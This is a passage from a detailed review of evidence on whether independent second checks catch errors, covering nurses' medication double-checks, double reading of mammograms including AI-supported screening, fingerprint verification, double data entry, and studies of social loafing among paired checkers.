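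The largest benefit was in a Finnish hospital, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to 122 adult patients. Double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error than other doses did (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). Direct observation makes this result more trustworthy than a count of incident reports, but the checks were not randomly assigned. Nurses double-checked 81% of doses, and the other 19% may have been the ones they gave in a hurry.

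At a children's hospital in Glasgow, staff reported 195 medication errors over 65 months, 130 of which had happened despite a double-check. Such incident reports can easily mislead, because their meaning depends on how many doses the nurses double-checked. If they checked 90% of doses, the error rate with a check was only about a quarter of the rate without one. If they checked about 70%, the two rates were about the same. The hospital's pharmacy also introduced double-checking during this period, and reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. With only 39 dispensing errors in total, the drop could be due to chance.

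Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) that all seven studies that compared error rates had favoured double-checking. That isn't quite right, because in a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when two people had checked, against 16 of 23 when one had. Reviews also disagree about the Australian hospital with only nine reported errors. Alsulami and colleagues put five of them in the double-checking period, while Koyama and colleagues put four there. ISMP is right that weak studies don't prove that double-checks fail, and the better studies do lean in favour of double-checks. But the number of studies that favour double-checking is weak evidence when some of them are biased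 in that direction.

### An intensive care unit that dropped the rule

Researchers can also study what happens when a hospital abolishes the double-check rule. Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan had completed at least four projects in five years to improve adherence to independent double-checks, with no appreciable change in error rates. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021) report in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* that when a nurse scanned a high-risk medicine, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32.

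The hospital then stopped requiring the check for most high-risk medicines in its paediatric intensive care unit. It kept separate procedures for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding, and nurses could still go to a colleague with questions. The error rate for the affected medicines was 1.21% before the change and 0.78% in the year after.

That improvement was not clear over a longer period. In *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) covered 40 months, 4,417 children and 37,968 doses of the medicines concerned. They found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. A double-check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94 minutes.

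If we assume that 2% of the children died before the change, and that half of the 4,417 came after it, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate to about 3.3%, or about 30 extra deaths. It would probably have missed ten extra deaths.

Nobody would expect an effect near that size. If single-checking let through 0.86 more errors per 1,000 doses, as in the geriatric trial, there would be about 16 more errors over roughly 19,000 single-checked doses. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 4% of administration errors cause harm, so fewer than one extra child would have been harmed. The true number could be several times higher for dangerous drugs, and the study would still not have detected it.

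Reported errors are a more sensitive measure, but there were few of them. Konwinski and colleagues give an interval of 0.02% to 0.08% for these reports. If that refers to the share of doses with a reported error, there were between 8 and 30 reports in 40 months. The percentages from 2021 are far higher, so they must have been counted differently. With about ten reports before the change, there would have been a good chance of detecting an increase only if reports had risen to about 25. Reports may also fall while errors rise, because a nurse who works alone has no colleague to notice a mistake.

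The study also had no comparison unit. The change came after the summer of 2019, so the follow-up overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have altered the patients and the staffing. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), a commentary on the study, suggests that computers now do most of the dose calculations and that barcode scanning often serves as a second check. If so, the result may not apply to wards without this equipment.

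The equipment also misses some errors. The same commentary describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The barcode scan confirmed that the dose matched the order, and the nurse realised that it was far too high only after giving it. A second nurse who only compared the syringe with the order would also have missed the error.

The Michigan results are good evidence that a well-equipped unit can drop a slow and unpopular check without a large rise in harm, but weak evidence about the rare disaster the check is supposed to prevent.

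### The dispute over mandatory checks

Westbrook argues, largely because of the time it takes, that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. In Sydney, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the search for that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook more recently estimated that second checks take about 300 hours a day at a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day, and cost about A$5 million a day across Australia. Hospitals would not save all of this money, because they would still employ the nurses, but the nurses could spend the time with patients. Some patients would also get pain relief or antibiotics sooner.

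ISMP defends double-checks but wants far fewer of them. It does not recommend them for all children or for all high-alert drugs, which are especially likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. It would use a second person to catch problems such as wrongly programmed pumps and mixed-up lines.

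ISMP also advises hospitals to look for gaps before adding another check. In its chemotherapy example, a prescriber, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate or confirm the patient's body surface area, but nobody checks whether it is the right day of the treatment cycle.

ISMP is too optimistic about how many errors double-checks catch. It says independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work. ISMP's own table includes a detection rate of 58% in anaesthesia, and one of 15% for wrong-patient errors when the nurses' checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identity. Double-checks at the bedside will probably catch fewer than 95% of errors.

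Both sides would scrap most of the checks that the Sydney hospital required, which covered 69% of all doses. They disagree about whether to keep a short compulsory list. The Sydney results provide little evidence on that question, because nobody there tried a short list. The Michigan unit is a better test, since its rule applied only to high-risk medicines, and its results give Westbrook limited support.

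The best argument for a short list of compulsory checks is that nurses ask for a voluntary check only when they are unsure, for example about a calculation. A nurse who programs a pump at ten times the right rate without noticing has no reason to ask. A compulsory check could catch that mistake if the second nurse really looks at the pump. The case for a list is therefore strongest for a few errors that are easy to make, hard to notice and dangerous, in places where a second person is already nearby.

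In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything (interval 2.11 to 18.6). Units with no second check had only 1.65 times the odds, compared with the same group (0.52 to 5.36). It would be strange if checking some drugs were more dangerous than checking none, so selective checking may not explain the higher odds. Units that had already noticed many errors may have responded with checks on their riskiest drugs.

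Hospitals may also want a second person for reasons other than catching mistakes. All 82 English trusts in the study by Halligan and colleagues required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs, and one purpose of these checks is to stop staff from diverting opioids.

In a larger test, described in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to replace routine double-checks with single checks in six clinical services at three NHS trusts, excluding oncology. Newly qualified and agency nurses will be able to use a "supported" check, in which they prepare the medicine alone but discuss a specific difficulty with a colleague. According to the trial registry ISRCTN (2026), this feasibility study runs until April 2028 and is meant to prepare for a randomised trial. The registry entry gives the cost of double-checking to the NHS as between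 £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, so the potential saving is uncertain, as is the risk.

The Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs* page describes a companion project in which researchers are observing which errors double-checks find and which happen despite them. Their observations could provide the detection rate that the Sydney study could not. But neither project will show whether independent checks work unless British nurses do far more of them than the nurses in Sydney did.

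## Whether independent second checks find more errors

Nurses on real wards hardly ever check separately, so Westbrook's team tested independent double-checks in a simulation. The trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double-check. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines, and planted errors that gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one across 1,160 doses.

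Single checks found 66.3% of the errors (95% interval 60.9 to 71.4), and independent double-checks found 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9). The double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines (2.1 to 7.8).

Dividing the two percentages gives a ratio of 1.17, but the team's adjusted estimate was 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21). The second nurse probably helped, by anything from a trivial amount to about a fifth. The trial compared two nurses with one and had no group that did primed double-checks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from working separately and how much from having a second person.

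### How far the result falls short of the formula

A single nurse missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss 11.4% of errors (0.337²), so a pair would find 88.6%. The second nurse would then add 22.3 percentage points to the detection rate, but the actual gain was only 11.4 points. The second nurse therefore found about a third of the errors that a single nurse would have missed, instead of the expected two-thirds. If each nurse checked as carefully in a pair as alone, this shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses.

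Allowing for chance variation in both percentages, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Using the adjusted ratio of 1.11 gives an estimate of 0.67.

The results also differed greatly by experience:

| Nurses | Found by one nurse | Found by two | Formula's prediction for two | Correlation that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 0.49 |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 0.17 |
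| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | None is high enough |

For experienced nurses, the adjusted ratio was 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44). The interval for their double-checks, 77.0% to 86.8%, just includes the formula's prediction, so their misses may have been close to independent.

Correlation alone can't explain the early-career result, because two nurses who miss exactly the same errors still find as many as one would alone. Single checks found 73% of errors and double-checks found 67%, so either the nurses checked less carefully in pairs or the difference was due to chance. Chance could easily explain it, since the adjusted ratio was 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) and the widths of the intervals (57.3 to 75.4 for double-checks, 63.6 to 80.7 for single checks) suggest only about 100 opportunities to detect an error in each condition. The trial therefore doesn't show that a second nurse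 makes early-career nurses worse at finding errors. But it counts against a large benefit, because even a ratio of 1.11 would raise their detection rate only to about 81%, far below the predicted 92.7%.

The difference between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance. The ratio for experienced nurses was about 1.29 times the ratio for early-career nurses, with a rough interval of 1.07 to 1.54. But this is one subgroup comparison in one trial, so hospitals should want to see the result repeated before they base rules on nurses' experience.

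The meaning of the 67% for early-career double-checks also depends on how the researchers classified pairs with one junior and one senior nurse. Judging by the overall figures, the early-career group had about 31% of the chances under both conditions. If pairing was random and a pair counted as early-career only when both nurses were junior, the share under double-checking would have been nearer 10%. More likely, one nurse's experience decided the category, or the researchers paired nurses with similar experience. If one nurse's experience decided it, some "early-career" double-checks had an experienced second checker, and the 67% doesn't measure how two junior nurses perform together.

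### Why a pair can find more while each nurse finds less

In an article two months after the trial, Westbrook wrote that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. The 10% seems to come from comparing a nurse who checks alone with the first checker in a pair, which is how the trial measured social loafing. It therefore doesn't seem to contradict the trial's main result, because the 77.7% counts every error that either nurse found.

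Two nurses can find more errors than one working alone, even if the first checker finds fewer than they would alone. If a nurse finds 66.3% of errors alone and 10% fewer as first checker, the first checker finds about 60 of every 100 errors. The second checker then has to find 18 of the remaining 40 for the pair to reach 77.7%.

If the second checker's detection rate also fell by 10%, two independent checkers at that lower rate would find 83.8% of errors. Reduced effort would then account for about five points of the 11-point shortfall, and shared misses for the other six. The estimated correlation between the checkers' misses would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25.

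The effect was much larger among early-career nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were first checkers. This implies that they found about 58% of errors in that role. Of every 100 errors, that left about 42 for the second checker, who found only about nine. So even after allowing for the first nurse's lower effort, the second nurse added little.

A hospital should care more about the pair's result than about the fall in individual performance that Westbrook emphasises, because the patient is safe if either nurse notices the error and speaks up. A better argument against requiring these checks everywhere is that the nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said the checks were not feasible on busy wards.

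### Wrong vials and wrong doses

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat an adult with sepsis in a simulation. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Nurses caught the wrong dose 9% of the time with a single check and 33% with a double-check. They caught the wrong vial 54% of the time with a single check and 100% with a double-check.

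The gap between the two kinds of error makes sense because a nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to know or recalculate the right dose to notice an error in a weight-based dose. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the dosing error.

The estimates are extremely imprecise. Koyama and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.0 (interval 0.90 to 27.74) for the dosing error and 19.9 (interval 1.0 to 408.5) for the wrong vial. The dosing percentages correspond to about 2 of 22 and 7 of 21 pairs.

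The design was also flawed because the two groups gave different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, because hospital policy required a double-check only for insulin. Nurses may take more care with insulin, which could explain why the double-checks caught more errors than the formula predicts (17% for the dosing error and 79% for the wrong vial). Two equally good checkers working independently could exceed those rates only by chance.

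In a simulation at a British children's hospital, 21 nurses found 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when checking alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when checking with a colleague. The problems included prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not have had. If two nurses each found 64% of problems independently, together they would find 87%, so the second nurse added about as much as a fully independent check would. Both methods took a similar time. But the nurses had only 42 chances to find a problem in the double-check condition, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

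Overall, more errors were caught in the simulations when a second nurse checked, and the benefit was smallest in the largest simulation. But as in any simulation, the nurses met errors unusually often. In Westbrook's trial, there was more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening allows a much larger test. Many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram. Independence is easy to enforce because software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Researchers can also find out later which women had cancer.

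Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. A team of 13 radiologists read each one twice, independently, and the programme called a woman back for tests if either reader was suspicious. (The paper uses "independent" for primed reading and "blinded" for the version studied here.)

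The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers added 612 recalls, of which 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms. Cancers found rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations, and false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7.

To calculate a detection rate, we also need to count the cancers that both readers missed. Over about two years of follow-up, the researchers traced 162 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. A supervising radiologist found another six by reviewing images that the staff taking the mammograms had found suspicious. Including the cancers the readers detected, the total is 866. The first reader found 71% of them and the two readers together found 81%, whereas the formula predicts 92%. The implied correlation is 0.54, close to the figure for the nurses.

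Some of that correlation may come from cancers that neither reader could have seen, because an interval cancer may have been invisible at screening or may not yet have existed. If half of the 162 were invisible, the correlation would fall to about 0.4, and if all of them were, it would disappear. A hospital that counts errors nobody could have noticed will also underestimate how well its second checkers perform.

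The extra cancers were also somewhat less dangerous. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman. Coolen and colleagues note that the first readers might have read differently without a second reader to catch what they missed.

### What happens when the second reader sees the first opinion

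A second reader who is primed, meaning they know the first reader's conclusion, could miss more cancers by trusting it. In an earlier Dutch comparison, also without a third reader to settle disagreements, independent double reading found 83% of cancers and primed double reading found 76%. Independent reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. For example, it led to 2.6 such biopsies guided by ultrasound per 1,000 examinations, compared with 1.4 for primed reading.

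*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For 34% of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, seeing that decision made the second reader more likely to agree. The second reader disagreed 33.0% of the time when the decision was visible and 38.6% of the time when it was hidden.

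But this happened only when the first reader recalled the woman. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second reader was just as likely to recall her whether or not the first decision was visible. For women attending their first screening, the estimates were 2.33% and 2.32%. One possible reason is that most mammograms are normal, so the second reader learns little from knowing that a colleague found nothing. A recall is rarer and draws attention to something specific.

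At the English centres, a third reader or a group settled disagreements (arbitration). After arbitration, independent reading made no clear difference to the number of cancers found (0.88% of women against 0.86%, odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.97 to 1.09). It was associated with slightly fewer recalls (3.96% against 4.16%), probably because a second reader who accepts a doubtful recall keeps the case from going to arbitration.

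The centres themselves may explain part of that difference, because first readers, who decide before the second reader does, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked independently. However, Cooper and colleagues also found fewer recalls with independent reading in the six centres that used both methods.

The English figures also show that adding a second reader doesn't have to increase false alarms. Among the 382,490 women whose second reader worked independently, the first reader alone would have recalled 19,456 and found 3,066 cancers. After the second reading and arbitration, the programme recalled 15,149 women and found 3,355 cancers, which is 9% more cancers and 28% fewer false alarms. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of two readers, because it doesn't count a cancer that the first reader spotted if the arbitrators decided against a recall.

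The Dutch rule accepts a suspicion from either reader, so it also accepts both readers' false alarms. Arbitration keeps the extra cancers the second reader finds but lets someone reject the weaker suspicions. In England, the two independent readers disagreed on 3.6% of women, so few needed a third opinion.

### When software takes over part of the second reading

Older software for detecting cancer on mammograms could roughly replace the second reader, but with more false alarms. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that in the British CADET II trial, one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The reader with software recalled 3.9% of women for further tests, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

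Newer AI has done better. In Sweden's Mammography Screening with AI (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

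*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8% with standard double reading (68.9 to 78.3). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, gives the false alarm rates as 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

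Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). This meets the standard set in advance, that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI lowers the rate.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme doesn't need two people to read every image. It is weaker evidence about the value of independent checks, because radiologists in the AI group worked with the software's help. The improvement could have come from that help, from giving the second human reading to the riskiest images, or from both. The software may also miss different cancers from those that radiologists miss, and would then add more than a second radiologist with the same detection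 rate.

### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners also use second checks, which they call verification. One examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene matches a suspect's print, and another confirms the decision.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different fingers, and five examiners made all of these errors. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of them did so at least once.

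Because several examiners had judged each pair separately, Ulery and colleagues could work out what an independent second check would have caught. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second check would have caught all six. It would also have caught most of the missed matches. But six false matches are too few to show that two examiners never make the same one. The examiners also knew they were being tested.

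Several fingerprint examiners made the same error in 2004, after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The FBI searched its database for a print from a bag of detonators and wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner, a supervisor and an expert appointed by the court all agreed with the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

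The people who confirmed the match knew that the FBI had already made it, so this was a primed check. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, also found that examiners had reasoned backwards. After seeing Mayfield's clear print, they started finding the same features in the blurred one from Madrid.

Independent checks might have prevented the mistake, but that is far from certain. The two prints were unusually similar, partly because of how the match was found. A computer that searches millions of prints for the closest match will sometimes return a stranger's print that could fool any examiner. Someone working alone, without knowing the first decision, would still have been looking at the same two misleading images. The Spanish police eventually had the right man's prints to compare, an advantage that a second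 look at Mayfield's print could not provide.

Requiring both examiners to declare a match would also let more guilty people escape identification, unless someone resolves the disagreements.

### Typing the data twice

Repeating the work separately seems to help most with data entry. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods for typing 30 sheets of data into a computer. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper. The third typed everything twice, and the computer flagged any differences.

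The group that checked its entries by eye made about 31 times as many errors as the group that typed them twice. Checking by eye was not significantly better than not checking. As a result of the errors, 66% of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a questionnaire's items are. Almost none of the wrong entries were blank or outside the permitted range, so a scan for impossible values would have missed nearly all of them.

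The same student did both rounds of typing, so a second person can't explain the benefit. It came from retyping the numbers from the original sheet and having a computer compare the two versions. A student who checks by eye has already seen the typed number and can easily read a wrong digit as the right one. With double typing, an error goes undetected only if the student makes the same mistake in the same place both times.

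Typing the data twice can't catch a mistake on the original sheet, and an unclear 7 may look like a 1 both times. It also roughly doubles the typing.

### Which tasks reward independence, and at what price

Independent checks are most useful when each person can reach a definite answer before seeing the other's, and a mismatch is obvious. Data entry fits this description almost perfectly, and so does a dose calculation if the second nurse works it out again from the prescription.

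For checks that consist of reading and comparing, precise instructions may help more than separating the two checkers. In the simulation cited by ISMP, second nurses caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when they used a checklist with an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

Making the second check independent helps less when the material itself is the source of difficulty, such as when a tumour doesn't show on the image or a stranger's fingerprint closely resembles the true match. In these cases, a different source of information helps more than a second person checking the same material.

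The cost of a second check varies widely. In the Dutch screening programme, each examination cost €66, of which less than 10% went to radiologists. If the two readings cost the same, the second cost less than €3.30 per examination, or under €4,000 for each extra cancer found. The second reading also produced about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer that the first reader found.

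On a ward, the nursing time needed to catch one more error depends mainly on how common errors are. Suppose an independent second check raises the share of detectable errors caught by 11.4 percentage points, as in Westbrook's trial, and takes the second nurse 6.4 minutes, the average for the mostly primed checks in Sydney. Catching one more error then takes about 19 hours if one dose in 20 contains an error that a careful nurse could detect, and about 940 hours if one dose in 1,000 does.

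## Whether people check less carefully when someone else also checks

The formula for two checkers assumes that each person works as carefully in a pair as alone. That assumption may be wrong. It seems to have been wrong in the 2026 nursing trial, where first checkers found about 10% fewer errors than nurses working alone, though a drop like this can have several causes.

An accounts clerk who is the second person to check each invoice might miss a false one for several reasons. She may have skimmed it because her manager only counts the errors that both checkers miss, which is social loafing. She may have noticed something odd about the supplier's address but let it go because her colleague was equally responsible, which is diffusion of responsibility. Or she may have been sure that the invoice was false but didn't want to contradict the finance director, who had checked it first, which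 is deference. Finally, she may have skimmed it because the first checker makes only one mistake in 500 invoices, and she wanted more time to check those of a new colleague who makes one in 20.

Counting the errors the clerk misses should reduce loafing, but it won't give her the courage to contradict the director. Checking a reliable colleague's invoices less carefully isn't obviously a fault. If she finds the same share of errors in both colleagues' invoices, an hour on the new colleague's catches 25 times as many as an hour on the reliable one's. The danger is that she won't notice when the reliable colleague has a bad week. Most experiments record only how much people check or how many errors they find, so they can't easily distinguish loafing from a sensible saving of effort.

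### From rope pulling to error checking

Research on loafing began with rope-pulling experiments. In 1913, Ringelmann reported that two people pulled with 7% less force than their combined ability, three with 15% less and eight with 51% less (Bertović, 2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*). Poor coordination could have caused some of the loss, so in 1974 Ingham and colleagues ruled it out by having people pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. People still pulled less hard when they thought they had one or two partners, but believing they had more made no further difference.

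Loafing also affects tasks that need attention. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, cites a 1989 study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The main meta-analysis (Karau and Williams, 1993) found loafing in both physical and mental tasks. The effect was usually moderate in size, and somewhat weaker among women and in Eastern cultures. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when they expect their partner to do well, and when their work only duplicates the partner's. All three conditions are common in second checks. But people sometimes show social compensation, working harder in a group to make up for a weak partner, especially when the task matters to them.

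### Two people watching the same system

The clearest evidence of loafing in safety checks comes from pairs who monitor a machine at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant: verifying an automatic controller's diagnoses by opening two readings for each, doing mental arithmetic, and exchanging coolant. Some participants worked alone. The rest learned that a partner was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

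People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Each pair covered 125 on average. If each partner had checked as many as a person working alone, and had chosen which ones independently, the pair would have covered about 137. People working alone checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

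The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. But the study was too small to establish that. A rough 95% interval for the pairs' advantage runs from 6 fewer checks to 31 more, which includes the 25 extra checks that two fully diligent people would have managed. The correct interval is probably wider, because the reported statistics suggest that the analysis counted each pair's score twice. The controller also never failed, so the study measured effort but could not measure missed failures.

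Two other publications did include failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) studied 46 people and found that those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also by Cymek, people judged only as a pair found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two members found no more failures than one person working alone.

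Skitka compared 48 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone with 48 crews of two. An automatic aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. One possible explanation is that crew members checked less carefully because they shared the task, but Skitka did not measure effort. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they were not monitoring full-time.

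### One person checking after another

In most four-eyes controls, the second person starts after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement by asking people to check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second person could not see the first person's ratings, neither put in less effort than someone working alone. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

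Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, then removed the other tasks. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for 36 letter Es while ignoring letter Fs. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved, so the computer could record how long people searched and how much of the image they covered. A coloured frame put slight pressure on anyone who averaged more than nine seconds per image.

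In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were first inspectors and 21 believed they were second inspectors. Nobody saw a partner's marks. In the second experiment, with 19 people in each group, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. These marks showed every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80.

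| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: area searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Independent: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Primed: area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Primed: time per image | 7.6 s | 8.9 s | 7.0 s | 16.0 s |
| Primed: targets found in the last 80 images | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Primed: false alarms over 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

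The independent inspectors showed no sign of loafing in the time they spent, the area they inspected or the number of targets they found. With about 20 people in each group, Cymek could reliably detect only large differences, but the results are evidence against a big drop. A rough interval for the second inspectors runs from finding 10% fewer targets than people working alone to finding 39% more.

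The independent pairs also found 71% of the targets together, close to the 73% the formula predicts for two people with unrelated misses, given how many targets first and second inspectors found individually. However, the partners' computers were not really connected. Cymek combined their results afterwards, so the partners could not influence each other.

In the primed experiment, second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors. Most of that gap arose because first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent longer than people working alone. Second inspectors spent only 8% less time than people working alone, and this difference could be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from 23% less time to 8% more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that second inspectors loafed, though it can't rule out a moderate amount of loafing.

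Second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They may have become reluctant to mark anything, since their partner had left nothing for them to find in 240 images. People tend to miss things they rarely come across, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A very good first checker could therefore make the second one worse at finding the remaining errors, even if the second tries just as hard.

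The scripted partner in the primed experiment never marked a harmless spot, so the experiment can't show whether second inspectors would have accepted a false mark. Its pairs are also artificial, because they combine second inspectors who had followed a near-perfect partner with real first inspectors who found fewer than half the targets.

The time people spend inspecting and the area they inspect may also not show how closely they pay attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people look for defects on circuit boards, in some cases after a robot had inspected the boards. According to IFLScience, people who followed the robot caught fewer defects towards the end of the task, and the researchers suspected that these people were looking without really seeing.

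### How much the partner's reliability matters

In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) asked people to check documents for errors. Second readers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

People seem to judge reliability more by the work they see than by reputation. Bertović asked 55 people, mostly trainees in materials testing, to check a partner's report on ultrasound images of copper containers for nuclear waste. Telling some of them that the partner had many years of experience made no clear difference to how they checked. The report contained 13 mistakes, and most participants rated their own work above their partner's. On average, they reduced the number of missed defects and false alarms, but not the number of defects recorded with the wrong size. In a separate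 experiment, 29 people did the original inspection about equally well whether or not they expected someone to check it.

The reliable partner can also be a machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an automatic aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed only 0.18 of the same events. But those with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so relying on it was reasonable on average.

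### Where loafing is most likely

Loafing was clearest when two people monitored the same process at the same time and only their joint result counted. One reason may be that one careful person could fully verify each of the controller's diagnoses, so checking a diagnosis again added nothing if the partner had already verified it. In the image search, by contrast, a person working alone found only 40% of the targets, which left many for a partner to find.

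Workload probably matters too. The plant-monitoring participants all had other tasks, and the primed second checkers who cut their effort most were also doing three things at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of how people supervise machines, also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because equally busy people did not loaf when they checked chemicals independently.

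This suggests that a sequential check is riskiest when the second person is busy and can see the answer of a colleague with a good record. Many nurses and payment approvers work in these conditions. However, the experiments mostly paired strangers for about an hour. Colleagues who like each other may be less willing to let each other down, but they may also trust each other too much.

### Making each person's work identifiable

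The best-supported remedy is to let people know that someone will assess their individual work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who expected individual feedback found about as many failures as people working alone, and pairs then outperformed individuals. Manzey and colleagues also found that people loafed less when they expected feedback. In the document-checking experiment, accountability made people check more accurately and spend more time.

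Making people accountable may work less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots more accountable in a flight simulator, and this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

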